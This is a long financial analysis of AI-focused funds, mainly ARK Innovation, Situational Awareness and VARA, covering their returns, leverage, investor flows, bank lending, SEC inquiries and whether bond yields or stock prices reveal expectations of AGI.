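| Period | ARK Innovation ETF | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, in total | +165% | +74% |
| 2020 | +153% | +18% |
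| 2021 | −23% | +29% |
| 2022 | −67% | −18% |
| 2023 | +68% | +26% |
| 2024 | +8% | +25% |
| 2025 | +35% | +18% |

A $10,000 investment in the ETF at the start of 2015 was worth about $42,000 at the end of 2025. The same amount in the S&P 500 would have grown to about $40,000, with far smaller swings. A $10,000 investment made at the start of 2020, the ETF's best year, was worth about $15,700 six years later, compared with $23,000 in the index.

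Little of the money in the ARK Innovation ETF was there from the beginning. The fund held less than $2 billion at the start of 2020 and about $28 billion at its peak in February 2021. In early 2024, Amy Arnott of Morningstar estimated how much funds had made or lost for their investors over the ten years to 2023. She took each fund's assets at the end of the period and subtracted its assets at the start and the net amount investors had paid in, which left their profit or loss in dollars. By this measure, the Innovation ETF had lost investors $7.1 billion, and ARK's funds together had lost them $14.3 billion, more than any other company's funds.

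Over roughly the same years, the ETF's time-weighted return was well over 100%. Both numbers are correct because the fund made large percentage gains on a small amount of money and then large percentage losses on a large amount. ARK's ETFs have risen since Arnott's estimate, so investors who stayed presumably have smaller losses now, but anyone who sold in 2022 or 2023 missed the recovery.

### Wood's five-year forecast

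In December 2021, when the ETF was already about 40% below its peak, Cathie Wood wrote that innovation stocks were in "deep value territory". She forecast that ARK's strategies could return 30–40% a year over the next five years, a period that ends this month.

At 30% a year, money grows 3.7-fold in five years, and at 40% it grows 5.4-fold. A share of the ETF cost about $95 when Wood made the forecast, so those returns would put it between $350 and $510 now. After four of the five years, a share cost less than $80, and an investor who had bought at the end of 2021 was down about 19%, while the S&P 500 had returned about 52%. To reach even $350, the ETF would have had to gain around 350% in 2026, more than twice its gain in 2020, so the forecast has almost certainly failed by a wide margin.

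ARK's forecasts for Tesla have a more mixed record. In early 2018 Wood predicted that the shares would reach $4,000 within five years, which most of Wall Street thought absurd. Adjusted for a later share split, they reached that price in January 2021, two years early. In March 2021 ARK forecast $3,000 for 2025, with a pessimistic case of $1,500. After another split those figures became $1,000 and $500, and Tesla ended 2025 at about $450. The shares had roughly doubled since the forecast, a good return, but ARK had put the chance of a price below $500 at only 25%.

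ARK made one of the two missed forecasts within three months of its peak and the other during its slide. It bases these forecasts on estimates of future sales and profits, so they don't automatically fall when investors become less willing to pay for distant profits. If share prices drop as a result, the forecast return rises.

### Chip shares, leverage and the average hedge fund

Investors could bet on AI in 2025 without a hedge fund. The PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies, gained about 42% that year. Anyone with a brokerage account could also buy an ETF that aims for three times the daily return of a similar index.

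| Investment | Approximate return in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | +205% |
| VARA's AI Fund, from March | +113% |
| Triple-leveraged chip ETF | +55% |
| PHLX Semiconductor index | +42% |
| ARK Innovation ETF | +35% |
| S&P 500 | +18% |
| Average hedge fund | +12% |

The leveraged ETF made much less than three times 42% because it resets its borrowing every day. If the index falls by 10% from 100 one day and rises by 11.1% the next, it's back at 100. The ETF falls by 30% to 70 and then rises by 33.3%, which takes it only to 93. Chip shares fell sharply in spring 2025 before recovering, and this effect erased much of the ETF's gain.

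Market exposure and leverage don't fully explain Situational Awareness's return in 2025. In the first quarter it lost about 12% while the chip index lost about 14%, so it wasn't behaving like a heavily leveraged chip fund. Over the rest of the year it gained about 246% and the index about 65%. The fund may have borrowed more after the spring, but it also owned some of the best-performing shares, including Bloom Energy and IREN, which both roughly quadrupled that year. VARA's hedge fund had an advantage in its comparison with the index because it opened in March and missed most of the first-quarter fall.

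In 2026 the funds moved much more than the market in both directions. In October the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 6.6%, and VARA lost five times as much. Many AI infrastructure stocks fell 30–40% that month, so a fund could have lost a third of its money without borrowing, and VARA's loss doesn't mean it had leverage of 5.

The average hedge fund lost 1.4% in October, according to an estimate by the research firm HFR reported in *Hedge fund dispersion widens to 20.9% as AI stocks fall* (Knab, 2026). The 20.9% is the gap in returns between the best and worst tenths of funds. If the best tenth made any money, the worst tenth lost less than 20.9% on average, so VARA did badly even by the standards of that group. The hedge fund average is a poor measure of whether Aschenbrenner or Hoskin can pick AI shares, because most hedge funds try to avoid swings like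 these. It is a better comparison for an allocator who could have put the same money elsewhere.

Part of the funds' returns also came from momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen recently to keep rising for a while. By 2026, buying AI infrastructure and shorting software was a momentum trade, whatever the reasoning behind it, because those were the recent winners and losers. Momentum can reverse suddenly. During the July sell-off, a Morgan Stanley momentum index fell 17.4% in four trading days, its worst four-day fall on record, while the S&P 500 stayed near its high, according to BigGo Finance. Investors can get momentum exposure cheaply from a computer-run strategy that doesn't rely on a view about AGI.

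### Why a 439% gain was a warning

*Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (Brown, 2026) argues that Situational Awareness's performance in the first half of 2026 was too good to be evidence of skill alone. Aaron Brown used to run financial market research at AQR, a large quantitative fund manager. His argument uses a 1956 result by John Kelly of Bell Labs about how much to bet when the odds are in your favour.

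Suppose a portfolio is expected to earn m a year more than cash and has a volatility of s, meaning that its yearly returns typically land within about s of the average. With leverage of L, its long-run growth rate is roughly

Lm − L²s²/2

The gain from leverage grows in proportion to L, but the damage from volatility grows with L². Long-run growth is fastest when L = m/s² and falls to zero at twice that leverage. Beyond that it is negative, so the investor eventually loses almost everything even though every bet has a positive expected return.

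Brown assumes, very generously, that an AI portfolio earns 40% a year more than cash with a volatility of 50%. The best leverage is then 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, and the typical half-year gain is 17%. By his calculation, a fund run this way would double in six months about once every three years and triple about once every ten. A six-month gain of 439% would occur less than once a century.

Under the same assumptions, leverage of 3.2, twice the best amount, reduces the typical half-year gain to zero but raises the chance of gaining 439% from about 1 in 280 to about 1 in 15. An investor who saw that return and knew nothing else about the fund should have become much more confident that it was taking too much risk. Brown says more bluntly that lucky fools who bet too much are far more common than lucky traders who understood the situation.

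His numbers depend on the 50% volatility, which is low for this fund's holdings. An investor who owned only SanDisk shares would have made about 260% between March and June without borrowing, so concentration could have produced much of the 439%. That weakens the case that the fund must have borrowed heavily. The warning still applies, because a portfolio that depends on one or two very volatile shares is also too risky to leverage.

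Brown's once-in-a-century figure also applies only to a single fund. If a few hundred funds took similar risks, one of them would have a half-year like this by chance in most years, and that fund would get most of the coverage.

### How little two years can prove

Fortune (2025) reported that some people saw Aschenbrenner as a rare genius, while others, including several of his former OpenAI colleagues, saw him as a lucky novice. It would take a very long time for his returns to show who was right.

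How long a fund must beat a fair benchmark before luck becomes an unlikely explanation depends on the size of its edge and how much that edge varies. If it wins by an average of m a year and the difference varies by s from year to year, it takes about (2s/m)² years to reach the usual standard for statistical significance. A fund with an edge of 5% and variation of 10% would take 16 years. Situational Awareness had monthly returns this year of +90%, +46% and −67%, so its variation is at least 100% a year. Even with a true edge of 50%, it would take at least 16 years, and with an edge of 20% it would take at least a century.

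The fund grew about sixteenfold from January 2025 to June 2026. Without its gains in April and June 2026, it would have grown about sixfold, and its first investors would have had only about twice their money by the end of September.

VARA's success is weaker evidence than a second independent record would be, because the two funds' holdings overlapped. VARA's older separate account would be more useful, but only its size is public. It grew from $542 million of gross assets at the end of 2024 to about $5 billion of net assets in the spring of 2026, and the client may have deposited much of the difference.

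Aschenbrenner published his argument about shortages in 2024, before the fund bought shares in the suppliers. This is evidence of skill beyond the returns, because it makes pure luck less plausible than it would be for a manager who explained his trades afterwards. I think he probably had an advantage in 2024 and 2025, when few investors took his forecasts seriously. But that advantage was in forecasting AI, and deciding how much to borrow is a different skill. His record on borrowing is short but still fairly informative, because one month like July is enough to show that the positions were too big.

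ARK's history is a good reason to be patient in judging the AI hedge funds. By February 2021 the Innovation ETF had multiplied its first investors' money about eight times in just over six years, while the S&P 500 had slightly more than doubled. Many people took this record, three times as long as either AI hedge fund's, as proof that Wood could predict the future of technology. By the end of 2025 the ETF had lost almost all of its lead over the index.

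## How investors, banks and regulators responded

Aschenbrenner had never managed a portfolio professionally when Situational Awareness took its first money from investors on 1 November 2024. The main US fund had raised $998 million from 65 investors by September 2025 and $1.76 billion from 93 investors by 10 March 2026, according to kiankyars (2026), a blogger who reconstructed the fund's history from SEC filings.

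These totals come from Form D, a notice that a private fund files when it sells stakes to investors. They leave out investment gains, so they show how much investors had put in by each date. Comparing them with the fund's returns helps show whether people invested because they believed Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI or because the fund had already performed well.

### The first backers of Situational Awareness

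The fund's anchor investors were Patrick and John Collison of Stripe, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, and Daniel Gross, who co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence. The fund had no returns when they invested, but Friedman and Gross knew the industry well enough to judge the essay's claims themselves. Both have since joined Meta to work on AI.

Several professional investors followed. Bao Yilong of Wallstreetcn, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, names Dan Sundheim of the hedge fund D1 Capital, Neil Mehta of Greenoaks, and Feroz Dewan, who used to run Tiger Global's stock-market investments. A foundation belonging to Gaurav Kapadia, the founder of XN, also invested. When Aschenbrenner tried to sell Anthropic shares in July, he turned to some of these backers for help, approaching Greenoaks and XN among other firms.

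Jane Street's investment in the fund surprised Wall Street veterans, because the trading firm very rarely gives money to outside managers. It also invests alongside the fund. With Intelligence cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that Jane Street and the fund were in talks to lead a $1 billion round for Fluidstack at an $18 billion valuation, up from $7 billion in December. Jane Street presumably agrees with at least part of the fund's thesis, since it buys the same start-ups.

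Personal ties mattered too. Dewan and Rob Granieri, a co-founder of Jane Street, attended Aschenbrenner's wedding the weekend after the sale to Citadel. Some backers may have trusted Aschenbrenner personally without holding a firm view on when AGI would arrive.

### What investors agreed to

Many investors in Aschenbrenner's fund agreed to lock up their money for years, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* (2025). The fund's offering documents set no limit on its borrowing, the size of its positions or what it could buy. Most hedge funds report results to investors monthly, but Aschenbrenner reported his only quarterly.

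An investor on these terms had little chance to notice a growing risk and no quick way to escape it. The fund went from heavily hedged to almost unhedged within a single reporting period, between the end of March and the end of June 2026. Bao reports that some investors had complained before the crisis about the borrowing and the lack of information.

The manager and related people owned about 4% of the fund in March 2026, so outside investors supplied nearly all the money. The minimum investment was $5 million, but a separate vehicle with the fund's name raised $25 million from 32 people in late 2024, an average of about $780,000 each. It probably let smaller investors pool their money, although its exact relationship to the main fund isn't clear from the filings.

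### Why pensions and endowments stayed away

Situational Awareness relied mainly on wealthy individuals, whereas a $45 billion hedge fund would normally get most of its money from pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and private banks. Bao reports that institutions were unwilling to trust a manager with no investment record. None of the investors named in press reports is a pension fund or an endowment. Graham Duncan, co-founder of East Rock Capital, which invests for wealthy families, comes closest to a traditional institutional investor.

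Judging by its filings, Situational Awareness probably got well under a tenth of its money from American pensions and endowments. These institutions usually invest in hedge funds through an offshore vehicle, because they may owe tax on profits that a US partnership makes with borrowed money. Situational Awareness's Cayman Islands fund had raised only $24 million from two investors by December 2024. In March 2026 the firm attributed $879 million of its $9.3 billion of assets to non-US clients, which presumably means the Cayman fund. Foreign investors also use such funds, so probably only part of the $879 million came from American institutions.

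Institutions have good reasons to insist on a track record. Their staff invest other people's savings and have to justify each choice to a committee. Backing a 23-year-old novice would be very hard to defend if the fund lost money, whereas a billionaire wouldn't have to justify the same mistake to anyone.

Aksia, a research and consulting firm that advises institutional investors, examined the fund and met Aschenbrenner in March 2025. It praised his intellect and connections in a report for its clients, but warned that overconfidence might lead to poor risk management, especially if the fund borrowed heavily.

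Aksia accurately described the danger 16 months before the margin calls. A client who ignored the warning and invested on 1 April 2025 would still have had about 6.5 times their original investment by the end of September 2026, even after the July loss. But the warning was sound, because that client would have come close to losing nearly everything.

### VARA's foundations

VARA's hedge fund started in March 2025 with the partners' own capital and had $1 billion of commitments within three months. New investors had almost no results from the fund itself to judge, but they could ask about the separate account that VARA had traded since 2022.

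VARA had an easier start with institutions than Situational Awareness did, because its earliest clients were mainly foundations. If those clients were as close to effective altruism as the firm's name and staff suggest, they had probably thought about transformative AI long before they saw any returns from it. They also took less risk at first, because the original account held only long positions.

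By the spring of 2026, both firms were looking for someone to market their funds. Situational Awareness hired Niki Webster, who had worked in capital introduction at Goldman Sachs. In capital introduction, a prime broker arranges meetings between hedge funds and possible investors. The bank also benefits, because a larger fund can borrow and trade more.

### What the banks earned

A prime broker earns interest and fees from lending to an AI fund whether the fund's bets succeed or fail, as long as the collateral covers the loan, so it doesn't need a view on AGI to lend.

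Goldman Sachs earned more than $200 million in fees from Situational Awareness in 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Goldman earned fees of over $200m from Situational Awareness*, which cites the Financial Times. Those fees made the two-year-old firm the largest hedge fund client of Goldman's prime brokerage.

Interest on loans probably wasn't the main source of those fees. If Goldman charged the fund one percentage point more than the money cost the bank, it would have needed an average loan of about $34 billion to earn $200 million in the seven months to July. That is more than the fund's own capital at its likely peak. Goldman must have charged a wider margin or earned a lot from executing trades and selling options.

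### What the banks saw

Some banks offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital, NDTV reports. With that much borrowing, a fall of 17–20% in the fund's assets would have wiped out its capital.

The offers may have looked more sensible when the banks made them. Prime brokers usually set lending limits by estimating how much a whole portfolio could lose, and hedges reduce that estimate. The fund gave up almost all of its puts between March and June, so a loan that was reasonable in March could have been reckless by June.

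The fund probably borrowed less than the banks offered. In March 2026 it reported gross assets of $9.3 billion to the SEC, without deducting debts. Its own capital at the start of the year was probably $3–4 billion, judging by the $1.5 billion it managed in the summer of 2025, its later returns and the new money reported on its Form D. That implies leverage of between 2.3 and 3.1 if the $9.3 billion is a year-end figure, and less if it dates from March, because the fund's capital had grown a great deal by then.

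At least two lenders looked at the fund and declined. Barclays was worried about how much of the fund's money was in one sector. Jefferies was concerned about the fund's hedging arrangements, according to Hedgeweek. The July losses justified both concerns.

| Bank or broker | Before the July losses | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | A main lender | Still a broker for the fund |
| JPMorgan | A main lender | Ended its lending |
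| Bank of America | Prime broker | Still a broker for the fund |
| Citigroup | Broker | Still a broker for the fund |
| Barclays | Refused | No change reported |
| Jefferies | Refused | In talks by November |
| Clear Street | No role reported | Began working with the fund |

Barclays and Jefferies gave up fees that Goldman collected. The lenders that accepted the fund seem to have avoided large losses, because the sale to Citadel raised enough to repay them. Their collateral and their power to make margin calls protected them at the expense of the fund's investors. A bank that considered only its own results could conclude that lending to Situational Awareness was a good decision.

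### ARK's investors and its critics

The ARK Innovation ETF had no minimum investment and no lock-up, so investors could act on its returns within a day. They put about $9.6 billion into the fund in 2020, when it gained 153%, and roughly $5 billion more in 2021, mostly early that year, when the fund was near its peak.

Investors then behaved less like people chasing returns. In 2022 they put over $1 billion more into the ETF than they took out, even though it lost two-thirds of its value. Wood encouraged them to keep buying as the price fell, which lowers the average price an investor has paid. Some of these buyers presumably believed in the companies, though others may have been hoping for gains like those of 2020.

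Many investors left ARK's Innovation ETF as it recovered. They withdrew money in 2023, when it gained 68%, and withdrew it faster in early 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that April that investors had taken a net $2.2 billion out of ARK's six actively managed ETFs since January, far more than in the whole of 2023. The Innovation ETF held about $9 billion at the end of 2023. Its returns would have turned that into about $13 billion by the end of 2025, but it held less than $10 billion by then, so investors must have withdrawn several billion dollars.

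In March 2022 Morningstar analyst Robby Greengold cut the ETF's rating from Neutral to Negative, the lowest of Morningstar's five grades. He criticised ARK's risk management, arguing that Wood relied on her instincts to build the portfolio. She had cut the number of holdings from about 60 to 35 while prices were falling, which he said made the fund depend even more on a few volatile companies. Greengold also criticised the inexperience and high turnover of ARK's analysts.

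Wood replied that Morningstar didn't understand what ARK was doing. Morningstar sorts funds into "style boxes" by the size and type of company they own, and she expected the boxes to become obsolete as technology blurred the lines between industries. She has also argued that index funds are riskier, because they own the established companies that innovation will displace.

That is a fair defence of owning unusual companies, but it doesn't answer Greengold's main point. A manager can be right that robotaxis and gene editing will matter and still put too much money into companies whose shares all fall together. Aksia and Barclays later had a similar worry about Situational Awareness, and none of the three had to decide whether the fund manager's technology forecast was correct.

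### Withdrawals and new money after July

Many of Situational Awareness's early investors could first withdraw their money in September 2026. The fund hasn't published how much they withdrew. It had about $10 billion after the sale to Citadel and gained about 6% in August and September, and Hedgeweek still put it at more than $10 billion in November. Very large withdrawals by then are therefore unlikely, but the figures are too rough to rule out withdrawals of several hundred million dollars.

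More investors may leave at the end of the year. Hedge funds usually require 30 to 90 days' notice, so an investor who decided to leave in October might not receive any money until January. Early investors have less reason to leave quickly than those who joined in the spring, because they still have large gains and the fund's stake in Anthropic only recently became publicly traded.

Hedge fund investors generally haven't panicked. SS&C GlobeOp, a hedge fund administrator, measures the withdrawal notices its client funds receive each month as a share of the assets it administers. The share was 1.62% in October, and most of those withdrawals were due around the end of the year, according to *Hedge Fund Redemption Notices Fell to 1.62% in October* (2026). It rose to 2.31% in November but stayed below the five-year November average of 2.91%, according to Knab's *Hedge fund redemption notices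 climb ahead of year-end* (2026).

These figures provide almost no information about Situational Awareness. SS&C's platform covers roughly 10% of the world's hedge fund assets, and in March the fund listed a different administrator, Stone Coast Fund Services, so the index could have stayed the same even if all the fund's investors had asked for their money back.

Aschenbrenner told investors in November that the fund isn't accepting new money for now. He has discussed raising more in 2027 and talked to banks about borrowing again, but he hasn't settled either plan. Insiders call the project "Situational Awareness 2.0".

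Aschenbrenner is also building the kind of firm that institutions prefer. It has grown from eight employees to about 30, and Dina reports that the new staff include a chief compliance officer, Kimberly Summe. Pensions and endowments stayed away because he had no track record, and he can now show them two years of results. But those results include a month in which the fund lost two-thirds of its value, so the new staff may not be enough to persuade them to invest.

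JPMorgan told the fund after the losses that it would end their lending relationship, according to *JPMorgan curbed lending to Situational Awareness after AI losses, source says*, a September Reuters report carried by KSL. Goldman, Citigroup and Bank of America kept the fund as a client. They take little risk by doing so while the fund isn't borrowing, and they will be well placed to lend if Aschenbrenner decides to borrow again. The terms of any new loans will be better evidence of what the banks learned in July than their decision to stay.

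### The SEC's subpoenas

In August 2026 the SEC subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. Dina reports that the SEC asked when the fund had made its trades and what the fund had told its lenders about its borrowing. The SEC also ordered the banks to preserve any information they held on the firm.

The SEC had not publicly accused anyone of wrongdoing as of early December. Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) notes that an inquiry doesn't mean a firm is the target of an investigation, and that many inquiries end without any action. The fund said regulators could be expected to look closely at any prominent fund with large gains or dramatic losses, and promised to cooperate fully.

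The SEC already had some information about the fund's borrowing, because large hedge funds report it confidentially on Form PF. But the form doesn't include the time of each trade or the messages between a fund and its banks. Regulators would need both to reconstruct the last week of July, including who knew that the fund had to sell and whether anyone traded on that knowledge. They would also need the messages to check what each bank knew about the fund's other loans.

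When Archegos collapsed in 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion, partly because none of them knew how much it had borrowed from the others. A jury later convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud, including misleading the banks. Nobody has alleged anything similar about Situational Awareness, whose lenders got their money back.

Central banks are concerned instead with whether a hedge fund's failure could damage the banks that lend to it. In November the European Central Bank contacted BNP Paribas and Société Générale about their exposure to hedge funds, according to a Hedgeweek headline. Neither is among the four banks that the SEC subpoenaed, so the questions may have been about hedge fund lending in general. Unlike any single lender, a supervisor can add up a fund's loans from several banks, so it may notice when they have all accepted the same shares as security.

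### Whether investors backed the thesis or the returns

The earliest investors in both hedge funds mostly backed the thesis or the people behind it, but most of the money came later, probably from investors attracted by the returns.

| Date | Raised by Situational Awareness so far | Results investors could see |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First sales | None |
| September 2025 | $998 million | +47% in the first half of 2025 |
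| March 2026 | $1.76 billion | About +200% in 2025 |
| June 2026 | Perhaps $5–8 billion | About +270% from January to May |

The last row is an estimate based on the fund reaching about $30 billion at the end of June, which would have required $3–6 billion of new money during 2026. On that assumption, more than 60% of all the money arrived after the fund had tripled its first investors' stakes.

VARA's growth follows a similar pattern. Its first $1 billion of commitments accounts for only about $4 billion of the $15 billion in its hedge fund at the end of April 2026. The other investors must have put in nearly $6 billion even if they all joined on 1 January and earned the full 90% gain since then, and more if they joined later.

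Timing alone can't prove that these investors were chasing returns, because the evidence for the thesis was also improving in those months. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and April 2026. Someone who had doubted Aschenbrenner in 2024 could reasonably have changed their mind because of that growth and invested regardless of his returns.

An investor who wanted only to bet on AI could have bought shares in Nvidia, SanDisk or a chip ETF without paying a performance fee or accepting a lock-up. Those who chose Aschenbrenner or Hoskin were paying for the manager's skill, and the returns were the most visible evidence of it. Many later investors probably considered an AI fund because of the thesis, then chose one of these two and put in large sums because of the returns.

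If Aschenbrenner raises money in 2027, he will be doing so after a quarter in which the fund lost 65%. It will be harder to argue that investors who give him money then are simply following a rising price.

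## Whether these portfolios test the AGI thesis

Investors who joined these funds because they expected AGI may never learn from the returns whether they were right, because a fund can make a fortune from memory chips without AGI arriving, or lose most of its money in the year AGI arrives.

### Four futures and five kinds of holding

A result is good evidence for a thesis only if it is much more likely when the thesis is true than when it is false. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and thinks AI infrastructure stocks have a 60% chance of tripling if AGI arrives by then and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If the stocks triple, that person should raise their estimate for AGI from 20% to only about 27%.

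The table gives a rough judgement of what would happen over about five years to an investor who already holds each position.

| Position | AGI soon, high supplier profits | AGI soon, profits competed away | Infrastructure boom without AGI | Boom cut short by financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory makers | Large gain | Gain, then large loss | Large gain while it lasts | Large loss |
| Power firms | Large gain | Gain, then some loss | Gain | Loss, smaller with long contracts |
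| Software shorts | Gain | Gain | Small gain or loss | Unclear, as buyers may return to software |
| Stakes in AI labs | Gain, unless suppliers take most of the revenue | Loss | Small gain or loss | Large loss |
| Long-term bonds | Loss, by standard theory | Loss, by standard theory | Small loss | Gain |

Most of the money that Situational Awareness and VARA have put into listed shares is in suppliers such as chip makers, memory makers and power firms. These suppliers do well if AGI enriches them, but also if companies just build a great many data centres. They do badly if competition removes their profits or the money runs out. The funds' returns therefore mainly show whether suppliers are prospering.

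If competition removed AI suppliers' profits, a fund that invested in those suppliers might lose money even while the world economy grew faster than ever before.

The boom could also run out of money while the technology kept improving. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that American data centres will need about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of US GDP a year. Capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should pass $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Outside lenders must therefore supply more of the money, often for sites that depend on a single tenant and on chips that may become obsolete early.

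A successful short of software stocks would show that AI had damaged an industry, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI had arrived. AGI would threaten software companies far more than new data centres would, so these shorts should distinguish AGI from an ordinary building boom. But AI much less capable than AGI could also hurt software companies by making software cheap to write.

The manager's trading makes the results even harder to interpret. A fall in Nvidia's shares would have helped Situational Awareness in the spring of 2026, when it held large puts on chip companies, but would have hurt it that summer, even though Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI hadn't changed.

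SoftBank's largest holdings, Arm and OpenAI, belong in the rows for chip makers and laboratories. ARK's robotaxi and genomics companies mostly don't belong in the table, since they could succeed or fail without AGI.

### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Long-term bonds are the only holding in the table that loses in both AGI cases and gains when the boom runs out of money. The reason is that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Economists express this with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

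r = ρ + θg

- r is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation.
- ρ (rho) is the yearly rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later, or because they may not live to see it.
- g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person.
- θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar.

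Take someone who consumes $50,000 this year and expects to consume $65,000 next year, a rise of 30%. With θ at 1, they need $1.30 next year to make up for giving up $1 now. If ρ is 1%, they need another 1% for waiting, so they will lend only at an interest rate of about 31% or more. If they expected their consumption to grow by only 1%, they would lend at about 2%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use these numbers to argue that interest rates can show whether investors expect transformative AI. Fear of extinction, which increases ρ in the formula, would also raise rates, because people who doubt they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save for the long term. A sharp rise in real rates could therefore mean that investors expected either a boom or a catastrophe.

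One test of the link between growth and interest rates compared rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations, using surveys that covered 89 countries. Where possible, it measured real rates by the yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, with an average of 0.53.

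At that average, ARK's forecast of 7.3% world growth, 4.2 points above the IMF's, would raise real rates by about 2.2 points if investors believed it and expected it to last. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates, which ageing populations, central banks and government borrowing also affect. The data also include no country with expected growth of 30%.

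The US ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, far lower than it would have been if investors had expected explosive growth. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that long-term rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or because markets were badly underestimating it. Aschenbrenner based his fund on the second explanation.

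### Why share prices are a poorer guide

Faster growth raises future profits, but also the interest rate investors use to value them. If a company's profits grow as fast as the economy, a simple valuation of its shares is its yearly profit divided by r − g, where r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate. Under the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + θg, so the divisor becomes ρ + (θ − 1)g. Here ρ is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer.

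With θ at 1, the shares are worth the same multiple of profit however fast the economy grows. With θ at 1.5 and ρ at 3%, raising growth from 2% to 10% cuts the multiple from 25 to 12.5. An AI supplier's shares could still rise if its profits grew much faster than the economy, but the average company's shares might fall.

Chow and colleagues give other reasons not to use share prices as a forecast of AGI. A private company might build AGI, a government might seize the profits, or the company might have promised to give them away. None of this affects an owner of government bonds, who must be right about interest rates but needn't choose between memory makers and laboratories.

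### What a bond bet would pay

A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment when it matures. Suppose an inflation-linked one will pay $100 in today's money in 30 years. If the real interest rate is 2%, it is worth 100/1.02³⁰, or about $55. If the rate jumps to 7%, it is worth 100/1.07³⁰, or about $13, a loss of 76%.

An investor who had sold the bond short would make $42. With θ at 1, expected growth would have to rise by only five percentage points for this to happen, though investors would have to expect the higher growth to last for the whole 30 years. If the real rate fell to 1% instead, the bond would rise to $74 and the short seller would lose $19.

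Uncertainty can push rates down even when people expect faster growth, because those who fear losing their jobs save more. The version of the formula that allows for this subtracts ½θ²v from the real rate, where v is the variance of growth. With θ at 2, a one-point rise in expected growth adds two points to the real rate. If people went from being certain about growth to thinking it could easily be ten points higher or lower than they expected, v would rise from zero to 0.01, which would cancel those two points.

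The link also weakens if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI creates new goods that keep an extra dollar valuable. Interest rates can rise for other reasons too. In the August Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) reports that data centre investment was pushing rates up, though weaker housing investment was offsetting this for the time being. Bonds could therefore lose money in an infrastructure boom without AGI, but it would be hard for such a boom to raise rates from 2% to 7%.

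### No public sign of the bond bet

None of these investors has publicly disclosed a large bet against long-term bonds. The bond short that Aschenbrenner described to Patel comes late in his scenario, so he may never have intended to make it by now. He credited the reasoning behind it to a paper by "some of our friends", almost certainly Chow, Halperin and Mazlish.

A 13F doesn't show a fund's bond futures, swaps or short sales of Treasury bonds, but it does show puts on a bond ETF. Situational Awareness reported nine positions for September 2026, none of them in a bond fund, and Aschenbrenner says the fund no longer shorts anything.

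SoftBank comes closest to betting on higher interest rates, though by accident. A company with long-term fixed-rate debt gains if rates rise because it keeps paying the old, lower rate. But SoftBank also has to replace its large bridge loan, and higher rates would make that more expensive.

Someone who expects AGI may also have little use for the winnings, because the bet pays off when everyone is about to become rich or about to die. Aschenbrenner disagrees. He told Patel that capital would matter a great deal in the decade after superintelligence, and that an investor might make 100 times their money if markets suddenly priced in AGI.

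### How bond yields react to new AI models

The Ramsey rule suggests that bond yields should rise when laboratories release new AI models, if investors take the releases as a sign of faster growth. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that yields fell.

They examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. Average yields on ordinary bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a 20-year zero-coupon bond by about 2%, so an investor betting against bonds would have lost money.

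One test of whether chance could explain the falls in bond yields around releases compared them with yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates. Within 15 trading days on each side of a release, falls as large as the real ones were rare (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested). With 30 days on each side, the result didn't meet the usual standard of 0.05 (p = 0.132). A second test, which shifted the yield data in time instead, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the two windows, neither of which met that standard.

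Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to sort the releases. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. General nervousness about technology therefore doesn't easily explain the pattern, which held when they dropped any one release.

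In the paper's simplest model, with θ at 2, the average AI release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, which lowers the real rate by 0.098 points under the Ramsey rule. It would be strange for investors to become more pessimistic about growth each time AI improved, and the paper considers several other explanations.

- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while those who hold safe bonds expect to earn less and so save more.
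- The rich save a larger share of their wealth, so AI gains that go mostly to them increase the money looking for a safe home.
- Faster growth would make US government debt easier to repay. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose this in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, but the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

Concentrated wealth could have a very large effect on interest rates. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe real rate falls to nearly zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Using a different model, Maresca (2025) had found that expecting transformative AI could push rates up long before it arrived. The bond investor PIMCO thinks AI may be good for bonds over the next several years, even if it eventually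 raises growth.

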